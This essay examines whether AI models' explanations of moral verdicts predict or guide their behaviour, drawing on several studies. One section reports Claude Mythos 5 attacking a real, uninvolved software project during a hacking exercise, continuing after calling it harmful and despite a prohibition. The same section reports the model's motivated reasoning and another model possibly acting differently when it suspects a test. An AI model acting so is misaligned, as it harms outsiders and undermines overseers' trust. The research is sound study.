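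The models never chose and reported in the same conversation, so they couldn't infer their preferences from their own choices, as Bem thought people do. They also couldn't have guessed from common sense that Macbeth likes low ceilings. This is close to what Cushman hopes for from people, because information that existed only as a disposition to choose became a statement that someone else could use. But the choices were about flats and refrigerators, not moral questions. The models also gave these reports when researchers asked for a number for each feature, which demands more than asking "why?" An ordinary explanation of a moral verdict may draw on much less of what the model could report.

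A good prediction also doesn't always come with an explanation. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own behaviour by working out its answer and then describing it. Anna could do the same by imagining her brother's request and noticing that she would refuse.

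### Predicting the next verdict

Mayne and colleagues had models act as readers and predict other models' answers to questions that included some moral dilemmas. Explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of readers' errors, depending on the model, raising the readers' accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Some explanations can do harm even when explanations help on average. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five of their readers to the wrong prediction. About 15 per cent of the weakest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they list. Among those commercial models, larger ones didn't reliably give better explanations. When the question was whether someone earned a high income, explanations misled readers more often if the person's education or occupation had been changed,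 but not if their race or sex had been. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting important considerations into words, and were not hiding a prejudice.

Models' moral reasons and choices are related to some extent. Kasat and colleagues sorted models' reasons into Kohlberg's stages and found an association of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the reasoning and the action chosen. The mismatches were largest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two large reasoning models. But the models gave such similar reasons in every dilemma that knowing the stage of one answer would hardly help a reader predict the next. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what raters reward, so their scoring may partly measure the effects of training.

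Agreement about verdicts can also mislead because Anna and the chatbot might condemn the same lie on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for many of them, select the grounds for their verdicts from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human judges in 88 or 89 per cent of cases. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' grounds by dividing the number both selected by the number either selected. The overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.235 for excuses.

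Two people did little better than those figures, at 0.42 and 0.265. The grounds the models favoured are stronger evidence that they differ from people. In one case, someone is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and says no, because he stole the car. All three human judges and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people said it was irrelevant to the toll, whereas all the models said it was morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). People also appealed to promise-keeping more than the models did.

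A person who rejects the excuse as irrelevant should also reject "no, because my car is blue", which is irrelevant but not wicked. If the models actually judged excuses by wickedness, they might accept it. Machidon and colleagues didn't test this, and they treat the selected grounds as what a judge expresses, which need not be what produced the verdict. Their result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that has agreed with Anna so far will keep agreeing with her, but it doesn't show that she could use its stated grounds to predict where they will disagree.

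### One explanation, two tests

An explanation can pass a test of prediction and fail a test of faithfulness. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers ask a chatbot about 100 requests to cover for a relative who skipped a family lunch. It calls each lie either wrong or acceptable and explains why. The researchers then alter each request in some way that might matter, such as how likely the family is to find out, and readers predict the new verdict. They get 70 of the 100 right without the explanations and 78 with them. The explanations have removed 8 of the readers' 30 errors:

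(78 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 8/30 ≈ 0.27

This is well within the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

Next, the researchers return to the original requests and change only what the relative did instead of having lunch, from watching football to going to the opera. The chatbot changes 15 of its verdicts and mentions the outing in 3 of those 15 explanations. The other 12 leave out something that appears to have decided the verdict.

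Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. If merely repeating the question changes 5 verdicts in 100, the outing accounts for about 10 of the 15 changes. At least 7 of those 10 explanations don't mention it. The explanations are therefore somewhat predictive, but mostly unfaithful in the cases this test can assess, which exclude the 85 verdicts that stayed the same.

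The two results are compatible because the prediction test never varied the outing. Suppose swapping football for opera had reversed 15 per cent of the new verdicts, and that reversals were equally likely whether or not readers would otherwise have predicted the verdict correctly. Readers with explanations would then get about 70 per cent right (78 × 0.85 + 22 × 0.15), no better than readers without explanations did in the original test. Readers without explanations would fall to 64 per cent. A measure of how much explanations help readers predict verdicts therefore applies only to the kind of cases tested.

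The gain from 70 to 78 correct guesses in 100 supports using the explanations to predict how the chatbot will judge similar requests, for example when deciding which kinds of case a person should review. It doesn't support dropping the review, because readers still guess wrong in 22 cases out of 100. The football result makes the explanations unsuitable for checking the chatbot for prejudice or telling people why it judged them as it did. If it condemned a brother for liking football, he would read a sensible paragraph about trust and not know what to object to. Neither result shows that any verdict was right.

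### Whether a stated principle guides what comes next

A person who adopts a reason carries it into later decisions. A chatbot's closest equivalent within a conversation is the text of that conversation. If it has told Anna that lies are wrong because they damage trust, that sentence is part of its input when she asks her next question, so the principle can influence the answer. The conversation doesn't change the model, so if she starts a new one, the sentence is gone unless the software has saved it.

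In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 cited a principle against taking active measures, then broke it when the researchers swapped the men and the women. The model answered the two versions separately, so the result doesn't test whether it would keep to a stated principle that it could refer back to. The explanation failed as a prediction, but the model might have kept to the principle if both questions had come up in one conversation.

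To test whether a model's stated principle guides its later answers, researchers could ask both questions in the same conversation and, in some conversations, replace the principle in the first answer with a different one. If the second verdict followed whichever principle appeared in the first answer, the written principle would be guiding the model. That wouldn't always be good, because the model may have adopted the principle for a bad reason. The people who approved of sacrificing one man partly because of his name were also consistent when they applied the same principle to the next man.

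A principle lasts beyond one conversation only if developers train the model on it. Kasat and colleagues cite An and Du (2025), who used reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning and improved models' moral decisions, even in kinds of cases that were not in the training. Kasat and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, which they think teaches the language of moral principles without the substance. They suggest that training needs to tie the justification to the choice.

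Success in such training is easy to misjudge. Plunkett and colleagues' further training made their models' reports more accurate, which is valuable, but it was meant to change what the models reported, not what they chose. If a developer trains a model on explanations of why lying is wrong and then asks it whether lying is wrong, the answer may show only that the model has learned the explanations.

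### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a model's conduct can differ from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

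The model had described its target as part of the exercise, so perhaps it was just mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. When they let it resume the task instead, it continued the attack, including in all 25 runs with 16 additions.

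The researchers also added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning, but the direct prohibition affected its conduct far more than the evidence of harm had. This is some evidence that a written rule can guide a model through a task. The researchers wrote this rule, so the result doesn't show that a rule the model had stated for itself would work as well.

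The researchers found that Mythos 5's answer to a question about the attack was a poor guide to its behaviour in the same circumstances. Anyone who relied on that answer would have expected the model to stop. But the experiment doesn't show the model stating a principle and then breaking it, because the researchers asked their questions separately from the resumed task. The model hadn't already called the attack harmful when it went ahead.

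Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between their statements and their actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that someone might be testing its values, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

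Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was doing something like motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the convenient answer that he wasn't. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never send it after a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

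Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20, reasoned in much the same way, but the comparison has limits. Her wish to keep the money explains her excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that the model made its arguments in order to complete its task, but they say this is hard to establish. In many of its attacks the model didn't consider harm, so it can't always have needed an excuse.

Some of the models' stated reasons may be useful even if they don't fully explain what stopped each model from attacking. In a larger set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 carried out an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly cited harm or the limits of the exercise, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that cite practical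 obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. If so, the stated reasons could help predict a difference in behaviour that the number of completed attacks doesn't reveal.

All these results come from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that they apply elsewhere. But they raise the possibility that a chatbot that tells Anna it would be wrong to lie to her mother might still write the message saying that her brother was ill, if he asked it to handle the family's correspondence and keep everyone happy. To find out, Anna would have to look at the messages it writes.

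### What the training rewarded

An explanation could predict a model's verdicts and guide its conduct and still be a bad basis for advice, because the training might have instilled the wrong values. The model that described its own code as insecure was right. The more accurate such a description is, the more it would help a developer correct the training, but nobody should take it as a recommendation.

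Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a fault of this kind led to the attacks. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue, regardless of the evidence. They say their evidence for this is indirect because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a principle that fitted the model's conduct on long tasks would mostly reflect what gets tasks finished. Someone who drew moral lessons from that principle would be making the same mistake as the woman who infers from a useless taboo that peaches are dangerous.

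Cushman's account suggests asking whether real outcomes shaped the training behind a moral verdict. The woman's recoil from a snake is informative because real snakes harmed her ancestors. Raters seldom see what happens after someone follows a chatbot's advice, so their ratings reflect how an answer looked to them rather than how it turned out. But the model also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had told lies, discovered them and lived with the results. Its training therefore probably contains real information about lies within families, and much less about situations that few people have faced or written about. This is another extension of Cushman's argument, and it doesn't show how much of that information remains after the model is trained on raters' preferences.

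The chatbot's explanation can't supply the missing evidence. If the explanation only restates what training instilled, citing it to show that the training was sound would count the same evidence twice, as the nurse would have done by citing her refusal in support of her aversion. Better evidence would come from outside the model, such as how often such lies are discovered and what people say when they discover one. On the second point, Anna can ask her mother whether she would rather hear that her son was ill or that he preferred the football.
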